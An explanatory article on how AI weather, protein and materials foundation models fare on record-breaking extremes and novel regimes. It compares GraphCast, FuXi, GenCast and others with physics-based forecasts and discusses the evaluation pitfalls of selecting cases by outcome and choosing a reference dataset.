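# How scientific foundation models fail on rare extremes and novel regimes

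## What are scientific foundation models, and what lies outside their training?

A scientific foundation model is a large neural network trained on a broad body of physical data, such as measurements, reconstructions of past weather or computer simulations, and then used for many different predictions. These models now forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins and simulate how atoms move in a crystal, often better than older methods or with a tiny fraction of the computation. Their success depends on their training data, which cover a limited range. Weather archives contain temperatures only up to the hottest day recorded, laboratories have determined only some protein shapes, and researchers have run calculations only at certain pressures. Users often care most about what happens outside that range.

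People use the term "foundation model" loosely. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (2026) follows the 2021 definition by Bommasani and colleagues, in which a foundation model is pretrained on broad data and then reused across tasks, whereas earlier practice was to build a new model for each task. A network that only forecasts weather hardly qualifies by that standard, but common usage is wider. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) counts models of proteins, molecules, materials, genomes and weather, and *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) extends the term to narrow models that only predict the forces on atoms. The wider sense includes single-purpose systems such as the weather model GraphCast and the protein model AlphaFold. It is more useful for studying unfamiliar cases because the difficulty lies in how these networks learn and has little to do with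 how many tasks they serve. The wider sense also includes fairly small models, since GraphCast has 36.7 million adjustable parameters while the biggest neural networks have trillions.

### Three families and their data

GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) is a fairly typical weather model. It takes in snapshots of the global atmosphere from the present and six hours earlier, and predicts the snapshot six hours ahead. Each snapshot is a grid of about a million points, roughly 28 kilometres apart at the equator, with 227 numbers at every point for temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at the surface and at 37 levels of the atmosphere. To forecast further ahead, the model feeds each prediction back in as input. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one specialised chip.

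Most current AI weather models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) explains that a physical model of the atmosphere spreads information from scattered observations into the gaps between them, producing a complete and consistent record back to 1940. GraphCast's developers trained it on the years 1979 to 2017. A network that learns from ERA5 therefore learns partly from the output of a physics-based model, and it inherits ERA5's faults, which are known to be serious for rainfall.

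AlphaFold is a structure predictor. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented the second version of the network. The network takes the chain's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins, and outputs three-dimensional coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen. It also scores how accurate each amino acid's predicted position is likely to be. In a blind test in 2020, the median error along the chain's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

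AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures. At the time, experimenters had solved the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins, out of billions with known sequences. Jumper and colleagues added some of the network's own confident predictions, drawn from about 350,000 further sequences, to a second round of training. The archive had grown to 250,441 entries by March 2026, according to wwPDB's *2026 News* (2026), though many proteins appear in more than one entry.

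The third family consists of interatomic potentials, functions that give the energy of a set of atoms from their positions. The force on an atom is the negative slope of the energy as that atom moves, so a computer can calculate the forces from the potential and use Newton's laws to follow the atoms through time. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine-learned versions work. Many of them assign each atom an energy based on its near neighbours and add up the results. They learn from quantum-mechanical calculations, mostly by density-functional theory, an approximate and computationally demanding way of working out how electrons bind atoms together. A potential that matched these calculations perfectly would still have the errors of the approximation. Most of the structures in the training data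 are near equilibrium, with the atoms close to their resting positions.

### Learning by average error

Training adjusts a network's parameters until its predictions fit the data as well as possible on average. With n training examples, inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ, it looks for the function f that makes

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where ℓ is a penalty for being wrong. GraphCast's penalty is the squared difference from ERA5. AlphaFold's main penalty grows with the distance between predicted and true atom positions, up to a cap. Interatomic potentials usually pay for errors in energies, forces and stresses.

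Rare cases add little to a model's average error. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 days, ten of them extreme, and errs by 1 degree on every ordinary day and by 5 degrees on every extreme one. Its mean squared error is (9,990 × 1 + 10 × 25) / 10,000 = 1.024. Eliminating the error on extreme days would lower this to 0.999. Cutting the error on ordinary days from 1 degree to 0.98, with the extreme days unchanged, would lower it to 0.984. By this measure, a 2 per cent improvement on ordinary days counts for more than perfect predictions on extreme ones. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in real weather models, whose training target rewards overall skill at the expense of rare events.

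Training a model to minimise squared error can also make its forecasts fall short of peaks, even with unlimited data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) gives the standard result that expected squared error is smallest when the prediction is the conditional mean, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability given what is known. Suppose today's weather implies a 90% chance of 35 °C next week and a 10% chance of 45 °C. The best single forecast by this measure is 36 °C. If the temperature reaches 45 °C, the forecast is nine degrees too low even though the training worked as intended. A single forecast that falls short of a peak is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the model cannot handle unfamiliar conditions.

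Test scores are also usually averages, and they can hide the same weakness. Creed and colleagues cite a benchmark on the energy barrier an atom must cross to move through a solid, which matters for batteries. Errors in the barrier reached 0.74 electronvolts where the error in the system's energy was only 0.008.

Conventional weather forecasting instead uses a solver, such as the one behind ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast (HRES), which starts from the present state and integrates equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture. The same equations apply when a temperature exceeds the local record. A flexible network makes almost no assumptions about the process that produced its data. Engelke and colleagues regard this as its strength between data points, but also as the reason its behaviour can be arbitrary where there are no data.

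Weather solvers, however, use grids too coarse to resolve individual thunderstorms, so they represent convection with approximate formulas. Messori and colleagues point out that formulas suited to most conditions may work less well for extremes. For proteins, simulating the physics of folding is impractical at even moderate sizes, so only an experiment can settle the structure of an unfamiliar one. For materials, the solver is the quantum-mechanical calculation itself, and researchers can rerun it at a new pressure to check a potential's predictions to within the accuracy of the calculation.

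### Four kinds of unfamiliar case

The mildest kind of unfamiliar case is rare but lies inside the training range. Much testing on "extreme" weather uses such cases. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), for instance, scores FGN, a weather model that issues probabilities, on temperatures beyond the 99.99th percentile. A one-in-10,000 value occurs about six times at a single grid point in 39 years of six-hourly data. In proteins, the equivalent is a fold (the overall arrangement of a chain) that only a handful of known structures share. In materials, it might be an atom midway through a hop between two resting places, a configuration that few training structures contain.

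An event can also be outside the range of the training data for its own location but not worldwide. In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai and dropped 144 mm of rain on the airport, a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares the storm with the training data of two AI weather models. In ERA5, twelve-hour rainfall over a box 100 km across peaked at 60 mm, while the previous maximum for that box was 33 mm. But the training data included many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north.

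For proteins and materials, "place" has to mean a neighbourhood in the data. A protein may belong to a family with no solved structures, yet have a fold that is well known from an unrelated family. A glass may be missing from a training set of crystals, even though many of its atoms have neighbours arranged much as in some crystal. Creed and colleagues argue that this second kind of overlap often goes unnoticed. Because potentials work from each atom's local surroundings, a material that looks new as a whole may contain little that is new to the model.

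Other cases lie entirely outside the range of the training data. In materials science, De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*, tested potentials at pressures of up to 150 gigapascals (about 1.5 million atmospheres), far beyond what most of their training sets cover. The equivalent for proteins is a fold that matches nothing in the archive. A model can still give a good answer outside its data. Jumper and colleagues show that AlphaFold correctly packed together the parts of a 2,180-amino-acid chain that had no relative of known structure.

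In weather, the worldwide boundary is harder to draw because it depends on which quantity one measures. Science Media Centre Spain's *2025 was the third warmest year on record* (2026) reports that 2023 to 2025 was the first three-year period to average more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. GraphCast's training data stop in 2017, so the planet's average temperature had left the training range, but temperatures in most places on most days had not.

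The hardest kind to spot is a novel regime, in which the relations between variables differ from those in training. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe in SIAM News how they removed all strong tropical cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, another weather model. Very low air pressures remained in the data, because winter storms in the middle latitudes produce them too. But the data no longer contained the tight link between very low pressure and violent wind that holds in the tropics.

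One protein example is a familiar binding pocket in which a chemist has swapped a few amino acids so that the usual drug no longer fits. The drug and most of the protein are the same, but the rule connecting them has changed. A strong electric field can also change the rule that an interatomic potential has learned. Atoms in ordinary positions then have a different energy than in the field-free training calculations, and a model that takes in only positions and elements cannot tell the two situations apart.

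It follows that checking each variable against its past range is not enough. At Dubai the low-level wind and the humidity were both high for the area, but neither was unprecedented. Their combination was, and it carried far more moisture northward than any earlier case there. Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose a place has had winds of 20 metres per second, though only with dry air at 5 grams of water per kilogram, and humid air at 15 grams, though only with winds of 5 metres per second. Multiplying wind by humidity gives 100 in one case and 75 in the other. Let the strong wind and the humid air arrive together and the product is 300, three times anything on record, while every instrument reads a value it has read before. (This need not amount to a novel regime: the storm over Dubai obeyed relations that were common in similar storms elsewhere.)

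The word "record" needs the same caution. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) counts a record whenever a value passes the 1979–2017 extreme for that grid cell and calendar month. A February afternoon can therefore break a heat record at a temperature the same place reaches every June.

### What counts as a failure

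An error on an unfamiliar case can count as a failure because it is larger than the model's errors on familiar cases or than a rival method's error on the same case, or because the model gave no warning of it. An error can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, and much of the disagreement about whether AI models "fail" on extremes comes from treating the criteria as the same.

De Breuck and colleagues tested five published potentials for materials under pressure. At 25 gigapascals, the potentials had errors between 56 and 68 millielectronvolts per atom. At 150 gigapascals, the errors ranged from 381, for M3GNet, to 4,976. M3GNet clearly failed compared with its own result at 25 gigapascals, but it was still the most accurate of the five. The same paper introduces a potential whose training included high-pressure structures, and its error at 150 gigapascals was 21. M3GNet's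 ranking therefore depends on which potentials it is compared with.

This dispute is sharper in weather forecasting. Zhang and colleagues found that single-forecast AI models did worse than HRES on record heat, cold and wind, although most did better on temperature and wind overall. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI models that issue probabilities did better on record heat than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes.

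Apart from their accuracy, models differ in how well they indicate which predictions may be wrong. AlphaFold's confidence score for each chain had a correlation of 0.76 with its true accuracy across 10,795 chains newer than its training data, so a biologist can often set aside the doubtful parts of a structure. GraphCast predicts one value per variable, with no estimate of its error. Wide disagreement among an ensemble's members usually indicates uncertainty, but the members can also all make the same error. When Sun and colleagues used the FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones to forecast Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, every ensemble member predicted that the storm would weaken.

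## Do single-forecast AI weather models underpredict record-breaking weather?

AI weather models that issue one value per place and time do underpredict record-breaking weather on average. They tend to forecast temperatures that are too low when heat records are broken, and over a year they forecast fewer records than occur. Researchers disagree about the cause. Neural networks may be unable to predict values far beyond the most extreme ones in their training data, a defect that would be more serious in a warming climate. Part of the underprediction may also come from how the models are tested, because a forecast of an average will look too mild if it is checked only on days that turned out to be extreme.

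### The records of 2018 and 2020

The main evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who searched ERA5 for records set in 2018 and 2020. They counted a value as a record if it fell outside the 1979–2017 range for the same grid cell and calendar month. The search covered 244,450 land cells outside Antarctica, at midnight and noon Universal Time. For 2020, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Heat records were the most common kind, but they made up only about one in 1,100 of the temperature values checked that year.

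These are not 162,751 separate events. One heatwave covers many neighbouring cells, and a hot week can add several records at the same cell, because Zhang and colleagues kept the limits fixed at their 2017 values. (Their reason was that the models do not retrain either, so a record in 2018 teaches them nothing about the next one.)

They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and FuXi (Fudan University), using root mean square error (RMSE). Over all days of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). Pangu-Weather did not, but all three AI models beat HRES on wind.

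For record-breaking weather the order reversed, and HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly every lead time. Its margin was widest in the first few days and narrower beyond day five. The result was the same in 2018, when Pacific Ocean temperatures followed a different pattern, and across seasons and climate zones. It was also the same when records were defined by comparing each day with the 31 days around it instead of with its calendar month, which cut the number of heat records to 90,471.

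AI forecasts were mostly too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and this bias grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES slightly underpredicted heat and wind records, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The AI models also forecast fewer records than ERA5 contained, while HRES forecast about as many as its own reference data contained.

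Zhang and colleagues add that the AI models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because they were all trained on ERA5. If they do share errors, a forecaster could not use one AI model to catch another's mistakes. The evidence for shared errors is weaker than for their other findings. It consists of positive correlations between the days on which different models forecast a record, but any two models with some skill will forecast records on many of the same days.

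### The case for a cap

According to Zhang and colleagues, the models "behave as if their predictions have an implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme value in the training data for each location. This fits the straight line, because if a forecast can hardly rise above the old record, every further degree in the real temperature adds nearly a degree to the error. The equations in HRES contain no such limit. Zhang and colleagues call the problem structural and expect AI models that forecast probabilities to share it, since those models learn from the same data.

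The test followed convention by treating ERA5 as the truth for the AI models and HRES-fc0, the fields from which HRES forecasts start, as the truth for HRES. This difference could have skewed the comparison. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from HRES fields, and scored every model against HRES-fc0. HRES again performed best, even though GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned its operational version on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year.

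They also checked whether the way they chose cases affected the result. They repeated the comparison using days on which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, instead of days on which a record fell. This left far fewer cases, and HRES still had smaller errors.

### Choosing days by how they turned out

That last check addresses a problem statisticians have known about for some time. Suppose that, given everything known today, next Tuesday's temperature follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. A forecast of 38 °C, the conditional mean, is then neither too high nor too low on average over many such Tuesdays.

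Now keep only the Tuesdays that passed some threshold u. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the outcomes above u average

μ + σ φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (u − μ)/σ,

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the share of it below z. Outcomes above 40 °C average about 41.05 °C, so the perfect forecast appears to have a bias of −3.05 °C. Outcomes above 42 °C average about 42.75 °C, and the apparent bias is −4.75 °C. For those above 44 °C it is −6.57 °C. Each step of two degrees adds 1.7 or 1.8 degrees of bias, which is close to a straight line, and this forecast has no cap at all.

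The argument also holds without a bell curve. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, October 2026), which re-ran the comparison, proves that even a perfect conditional mean is always too low on average when only outcomes above a threshold are counted. Raising the threshold can only widen the shortfall or leave it unchanged. The paper notes that the proof applies to one forecast situation at a time, whereas the published curves pool many places and dates, whose mix changes as the threshold rises. The growing bias should therefore be expected even without a cap on the forecasts, but the proof does not rule out a cap.

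Choosing days by outcome can also make bad forecasts score better than good ones. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to every perfect forecast. Over all cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, it was 2.12 and 1.61 respectively. The dilemma in the title is that always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy if the public judges forecasters only after disasters.

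### Why a physical run is not smoothed

Each HRES run computes one possible future, not an average. In the example above, a run might give 36 °C for one Tuesday and 41 °C for another, and it would exceed 42 °C about as often as the real temperature does. The conditional mean is 38 °C every time, so if the local record is 40 °C, the conditional mean never exceeds it, even though one Tuesday in six does.

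Real models show this smoothing clearly. Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, studied six AI models at lead times of 10 to 15 days. Over most of the globe FuXi's forecasts varied 25 to 75 per cent less than ERA5, whereas three physics-based models kept nearly realistic patterns of warm and cold. ECMWF's physics-based model also caught a larger share of extreme heat than any of the AI models, several of which had smaller errors overall. ("Extreme" here meant two standard deviations above normal, which is milder than a record.)

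FuXi also forecasts fewer wind records at longer lead times. In the re-run by Van Velthoven and colleagues, it forecast 1,096 two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, while HRES went from 4,438 to 4,681. Growing uncertainty can explain FuXi's drop, because the average of many possible futures becomes flatter as they spread apart. The extremes in FuXi's training data are the same at every lead time, so a cap set by them cannot explain it. The old record is not a hard limit either, since GraphCast forecast 3,888 heat records two days ahead, and about three-quarters of them (weighted by area) were records in ERA5.

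HRES must have had some advantage on records beyond escaping the smoothing. Suppose a physical run were only a random pick from the same bell curve. On the Tuesdays that passed 40 °C, it would still average 38 °C, because its variations would be unrelated to the real ones. Its RMSE on those days would be about 3.8 °C, compared with about 3.2 °C for the constant 38 °C forecast. HRES may have contained more information about those particular days, or leaned towards extreme values in general, like the extremist. The reference it was scored against may have been easier to match. Or the AI models may have done worse than even a perfect average, as a cap would imply.

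### ERA5 or HRES-fc0 as the truth

For temperature, the choice of reference dataset matters a great deal. Van Velthoven and colleagues used forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid, with cells about 170 kilometres across at the equator, and defined records relative to 1979–2019. They separately varied the dataset used to identify records and the dataset used to measure errors. The table gives the RMSE of two-day forecasts for the records in ERA5, in degrees for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind.

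| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES-fc0 | Cold, against ERA5 | Cold, against HRES-fc0 | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For the same forecasts on the same days, every AI model beats HRES on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but HRES beats every AI model when scored against HRES-fc0. Scoring each model against its usual reference, as in the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, reproduces their ranking for heat, with an error of 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast. The ranking also reverses over all days of the year. Against ERA5, the temperature error is 1.60 °C for HRES and 0.98 °C for GraphCast; against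 HRES-fc0, it is 0.96 °C for HRES and 1.36 °C for GraphCast.

The two datasets often differ on whether a record was broken. ERA5 had 7,754 heat records on this grid, and only 2,548 of them were also records in HRES-fc0. The datasets come from different versions of ECMWF's model at different resolutions, and neither is a direct measurement of temperature. Comparing the forecasts with weather station data could help show which ranking is more accurate, though stations are unevenly spread.

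For wind, however, HRES had the smallest errors on observed records at two, five and ten days ahead, whichever dataset identified the records and whichever measured the errors. Part of this advantage may come from selecting cases by observed outcome, which favours forecasts that lean towards strong winds. HRES leans that way relative to ERA5, forecasting 4,438 wind records where ERA5 had 2,676. On the days when GraphCast and HRES both forecast a wind record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5, 0.90 metres per second to 1.11. But HRES-fc0 had 5,096 wind records, so HRES did not forecast too many by that standard, and its advantage on observed records is harder to attribute to the selection of cases.

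### How far the original checks go

Zhang and colleagues anticipated both objections, and their checks deal with part of each. Testing all the models against HRES-fc0 removes the mismatch between targets. But HRES-fc0 comes from the same system as HRES, and they ran no matching test with ERA5 as the common reference. The re-run suggests that such a test would reverse the temperature rankings. The AI models in the re-run started from ERA5, which put them at a disadvantage when scored against HRES-fc0. The operational GraphCast did not have this disadvantage, and it still lost on observed records.

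To avoid selecting days by outcome, Van Velthoven and colleagues chose days when GraphCast forecast a heat record, using the version that starts from ERA5. Here too, the model ranking depended on the reference data. Measured against ERA5, GraphCast's error was 1.07 °C and HRES's was 1.31 °C. Measured against HRES-fc0, the errors were 1.09 °C and 0.90 °C. This test covers only one AI model and leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast.

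Zhang and colleagues also shifted each model's forecasts up or down by a common multiple of their usual variation, then plotted precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) against recall (the share of actual records that the model had forecast). Such a shift should correct forecasts that are only too mild, but HRES still outperformed all three AI models, which suggests that mildness is not their only problem. However, the analysis again compared each model with its own reference.

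Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, took correction further by converting every forecast value at each grid point into a set of probabilities, based on the outcomes that accompanied similar values. The only constraint was that a higher forecast could not imply lower outcomes. If 40 °C regularly follows a forecast of 36 °C, the conversion accounts for the difference. For all days, they then scored the probability of breaking the record, so false alarms counted as well as misses. With ERA5 as the reference, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time.

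This result shows that a smoothed forecast keeps useful information about records, but it cannot rule out a soft cap. A capped forecast that still ranked hot days correctly would score just as well, because the conversion would stretch its values back out. The conversion also uses outcomes, including records, from the same year it is scored on, which a forecaster working in real time would not have.

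Biegert and colleagues also summarise a parallel test for 2022, in which HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora started from the same fields and were scored against the same reference. HRES did better on observed records. After the conversion, it was still best at short lead times but no longer consistently beat the AI models. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms. The rankings changed mainly because of how the forecasts were scaled, and much less because of how well they distinguished record days from other days.

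Smoothing is weakest in the first few days of a forecast, so if it fully explained the advantage of HRES on records, that advantage should be small at first and grow later. Zhang and colleagues found that it was larger at short lead times and shrank later. HRES therefore probably does contain more information about records a day or two ahead, and its advantage on strong winds also looks fairly robust. For temperature, the choice of reference can determine which model ranks higher, and a general cap remains unproven. Temperatures read directly from an AI forecast before a record day will still tend to be too low.

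### The Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021

In late June 2021, a heatwave in western North America killed more than 1,400 people and reached 49.6 °C, 4.6 degrees above Canada's previous record. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet over the affected region, using the summer of 2022, when the region had no extreme heatwave, as a baseline.

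All four models performed poorly. More than a week ahead, the errors of HRES were up to twice their 2022 level, and those of the AI models reached three times theirs or more. Up to 6.5 days ahead, HRES had smaller errors than any of the AI models, which it did not in 2022. Pasche and colleagues suggest that extrapolation might be the reason.

The baseline makes this more informative than a single bad forecast. Each model was scored against its own reference in both summers, so the mismatch between references does not easily explain why the models' ranking changed. These three days in June were still selected for their outcome, since nobody would have studied them had they been ordinary. The results also vary by place and time. In the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES had errors of similar size, and no model was clearly best. When the heat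 broke in early July, HRES did worse than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, especially near Seattle and Portland.

### Why the latest review still favours physics

In November 2026 Messori and colleagues reviewed the published comparisons and concluded that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better, although AI models often do better on milder extremes, especially for temperature. The evidence on records is limited. Of the 73 peer-reviewed papers in the review, only a handful deal with records explicitly, and only one of those, by Zhang and colleagues, is a systematic global test.

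The review's formal corpus excludes preprints, which helps explain its verdict. This left out the two most direct challenges to the cap, the re-run by Van Velthoven and colleagues and the recalibrated comparison by Biegert and colleagues. Messori and colleagues do discuss the forecaster's dilemma and the choice of reference, and acknowledge conflicting results in the unreviewed literature. They recommend that future tests start all models from the same conditions and check them against independent data such as station measurements.

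The case studies in the review suggest that AI models often predict where and when a record will occur but not how strong it will be. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than the operational physics-based models, in which the front moved too slowly, but they did not reproduce the sharpness of the temperature drop. In July 2021, a storm in Henan broke China's record for rainfall in one hour. GraphCast located the rain better than HRES did but underpredicted the total by more.

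Almost all the evaluations on record-breaking weather that Messori and colleagues found tested single-forecast models trained to minimize squared error. A few published studies of AI ensembles had promising results on extremes but did not systematically test record-breaking events.

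## Do AI ensembles, which forecast probabilities, also fail on records?

AI ensembles mostly do not fail on records. In tests on the weather of 2022, they usually gave better probabilities of record heat and cold than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble (IFS-ENS), though their results on record wind were mixed. This comparison is fairer than one between a smoothed forecast and a single physical run, because both ensembles forecast probabilities. But much of the AI advantage on heat comes from days when no record was broken, and the ranking can change with the dataset used as the truth.

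### How an ensemble gives a probability

Each member of an ensemble forecasts one possible future. If 8 of the 50 members of IFS-ENS put next Tuesday's temperature above the local record, the forecast probability of a record is 16 per cent. The members' average may still be well below the record, so an ensemble can show a risk that a forecast of the average would miss.

IFS-ENS produces its members by solving the weather equations from slightly different starting states, whereas AI ensembles use random numbers. GenCast, a diffusion model from Google DeepMind, turns random noise step by step into one plausible next state of the atmosphere, and different noise gives a different member. WeatherNext 2, the operational version of FGN, feeds random numbers into several separately trained networks and pools their forecasts. Neither system is designed to output the conditional mean, so its members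 need not be smooth.

### The Brier score and its relatives

The Brier score measures how good a forecast probability p was. It is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. For the forecast of 16 per cent:

- if the record falls, the score is (0.16 − 1)² = 0.7056;
- if it does not, the score is (0.16 − 0)² = 0.0256.

If a record does follow 16 per cent of such forecasts, the average score is about 0.134. A forecaster who announced 30 per cent every time would score better on the record days (0.49) but worse on average (0.154). Statisticians call a score "proper" when forecasting the true probability gives the best expected result, as it does here. Checking forecasts only after records rewards exaggeration, and averaging a proper score over all days removes that reward.

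The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to the whole range of temperatures. If F(z) is the share of members at or below temperature z, and y is the outcome,

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It also equals the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. WeatherNext 2 trained on this score. Because of the second term, a model whose members all repeat the average scores worse than one whose members spread as widely as the real outcomes do.

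The threshold-weighted CRPS starts the integral at a chosen threshold, such as the record. For example, five ensemble members might forecast 37, 38, 39, 41 and 42 °C when the record is 40 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the score is 0.6² + 0.8² + 1² = 2.0, with one term for each degree between 40 and 43. If it reaches only 38 °C, the score is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2, because two members exceeded the record. The score therefore penalizes both misses and false alarms, by an amount that depends on how far beyond the record the forecasts and the outcome lie.

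Studies usually report skill, the percentage by which a model's average score improves on a baseline. A skill of 20 per cent over IFS-ENS means the model's average score is one-fifth lower than that of IFS-ENS.

### Record heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and GenCast with IFS-ENS on forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, made 12 hours to five days ahead. All three systems started from ECMWF's operational analyses, and the researchers used HRES-fc0 as the ground truth. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for the same grid cell, month and hour of the day, so a warm night could qualify.

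The study also included a corrected version of IFS-ENS, because forecasting centres rarely issue raw model output. The correction, called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to estimate the ensemble's typical error in each grid cell. It then replaced the ensemble members with a bell curve with an adjusted mean and spread.

For records three days ahead, the Brier skill over raw IFS-ENS was 24 per cent for WeatherNext 2, 21 per cent for GenCast and 14 per cent for the corrected IFS-ENS. A simple statistical correction therefore achieves more than half of the AI models' improvement, but WeatherNext 2 still scores about 12 per cent better than the corrected ensemble. Threshold-weighted scores gave similar results. The AI advantage was largest at 12 hours, at about 30 per cent, and had fallen to between 14 and 18 per cent by day five. It also varied by region,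 and in Australia and the southern middle latitudes GenCast's skill on records was only 1 or 2 per cent, compared with 9 to 12 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast. London passed its temperature record on 19 July 2022. Even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, all 50 IFS-ENS members were too cool, while the AI ensembles, especially GenCast, assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

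Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records. If a record has a true chance of 1 per cent, a perfect 50-member ensemble will have no member above it about 60 per cent of the time. The share of missed records also doesn't account for false alarms, so it favours ensembles that forecast too many extremes. The corrected IFS-ENS forecasts too many, and it missed as small a share of records as the AI models did (9 to 16 per cent), although its Brier score was worse.

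Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES was hotter than the average of IFS-ENS for more than 80 per cent of the records. A randomly chosen member would be hotter than that average only about half the time, so this is further evidence that HRES had some advantage on records beyond avoiding the smoothing.

### Can users trust the stated probabilities?

A model can score better than a rival and still issue misleading probabilities. For extremes, statisticians therefore check tail calibration. Events should exceed a given threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and the amounts by which they exceed it should match the forecast distribution of these excesses. To check the sizes, statisticians can record where each observed excess falls in its forecast distribution, on a scale from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Over many events, these positions should be spread evenly across the scale.

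Wessel and colleagues measured the first part with an occurrence ratio, the observed number of records divided by the forecast number. WeatherNext 2's ratio was about 0.97 and GenCast's was slightly lower, both close to the ideal of 1. Raw IFS-ENS forecast too few records, with a ratio of 1.48, and the corrected version forecast too many, with a ratio of 0.72. On the second part, both AI models came very close to an even spread.

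These results come from scoring forecasts against HRES-fc0, on which both ECMWF's system and the operational AI models depend. When scored against ERA5, the AI models had worse Brier scores than IFS-ENS for records three days ahead but better scores three and a half days ahead. An older version of GenCast, trained on and initialized from ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat IFS-ENS when scored against ERA5 but came last against HRES-fc0. Each model had learned the peculiarities of its own reference dataset, including its temperatures over mountains, which ERA5 smooths out.

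To get around this problem, Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 weather stations and defined records from each station's own history, so that the old record and the new value came from the same source. WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill on records of 10 per cent three days ahead and 19 per cent three and a half days ahead; GenCast had 7 and 16 per cent. Each AI model missed about half of the station records with all of its members, while IFS-ENS missed 62 to 63 per cent. ECMWF uses station reports to build both ERA5 and HRES-fc0, so the stations are not a wholly independent check, but neither AI model trained on them directly. The station results are the study's best evidence that the AI models' advantage is real, and they suggest that it is smaller than the comparison with HRES-fc0 implies.

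### Beyond the old record

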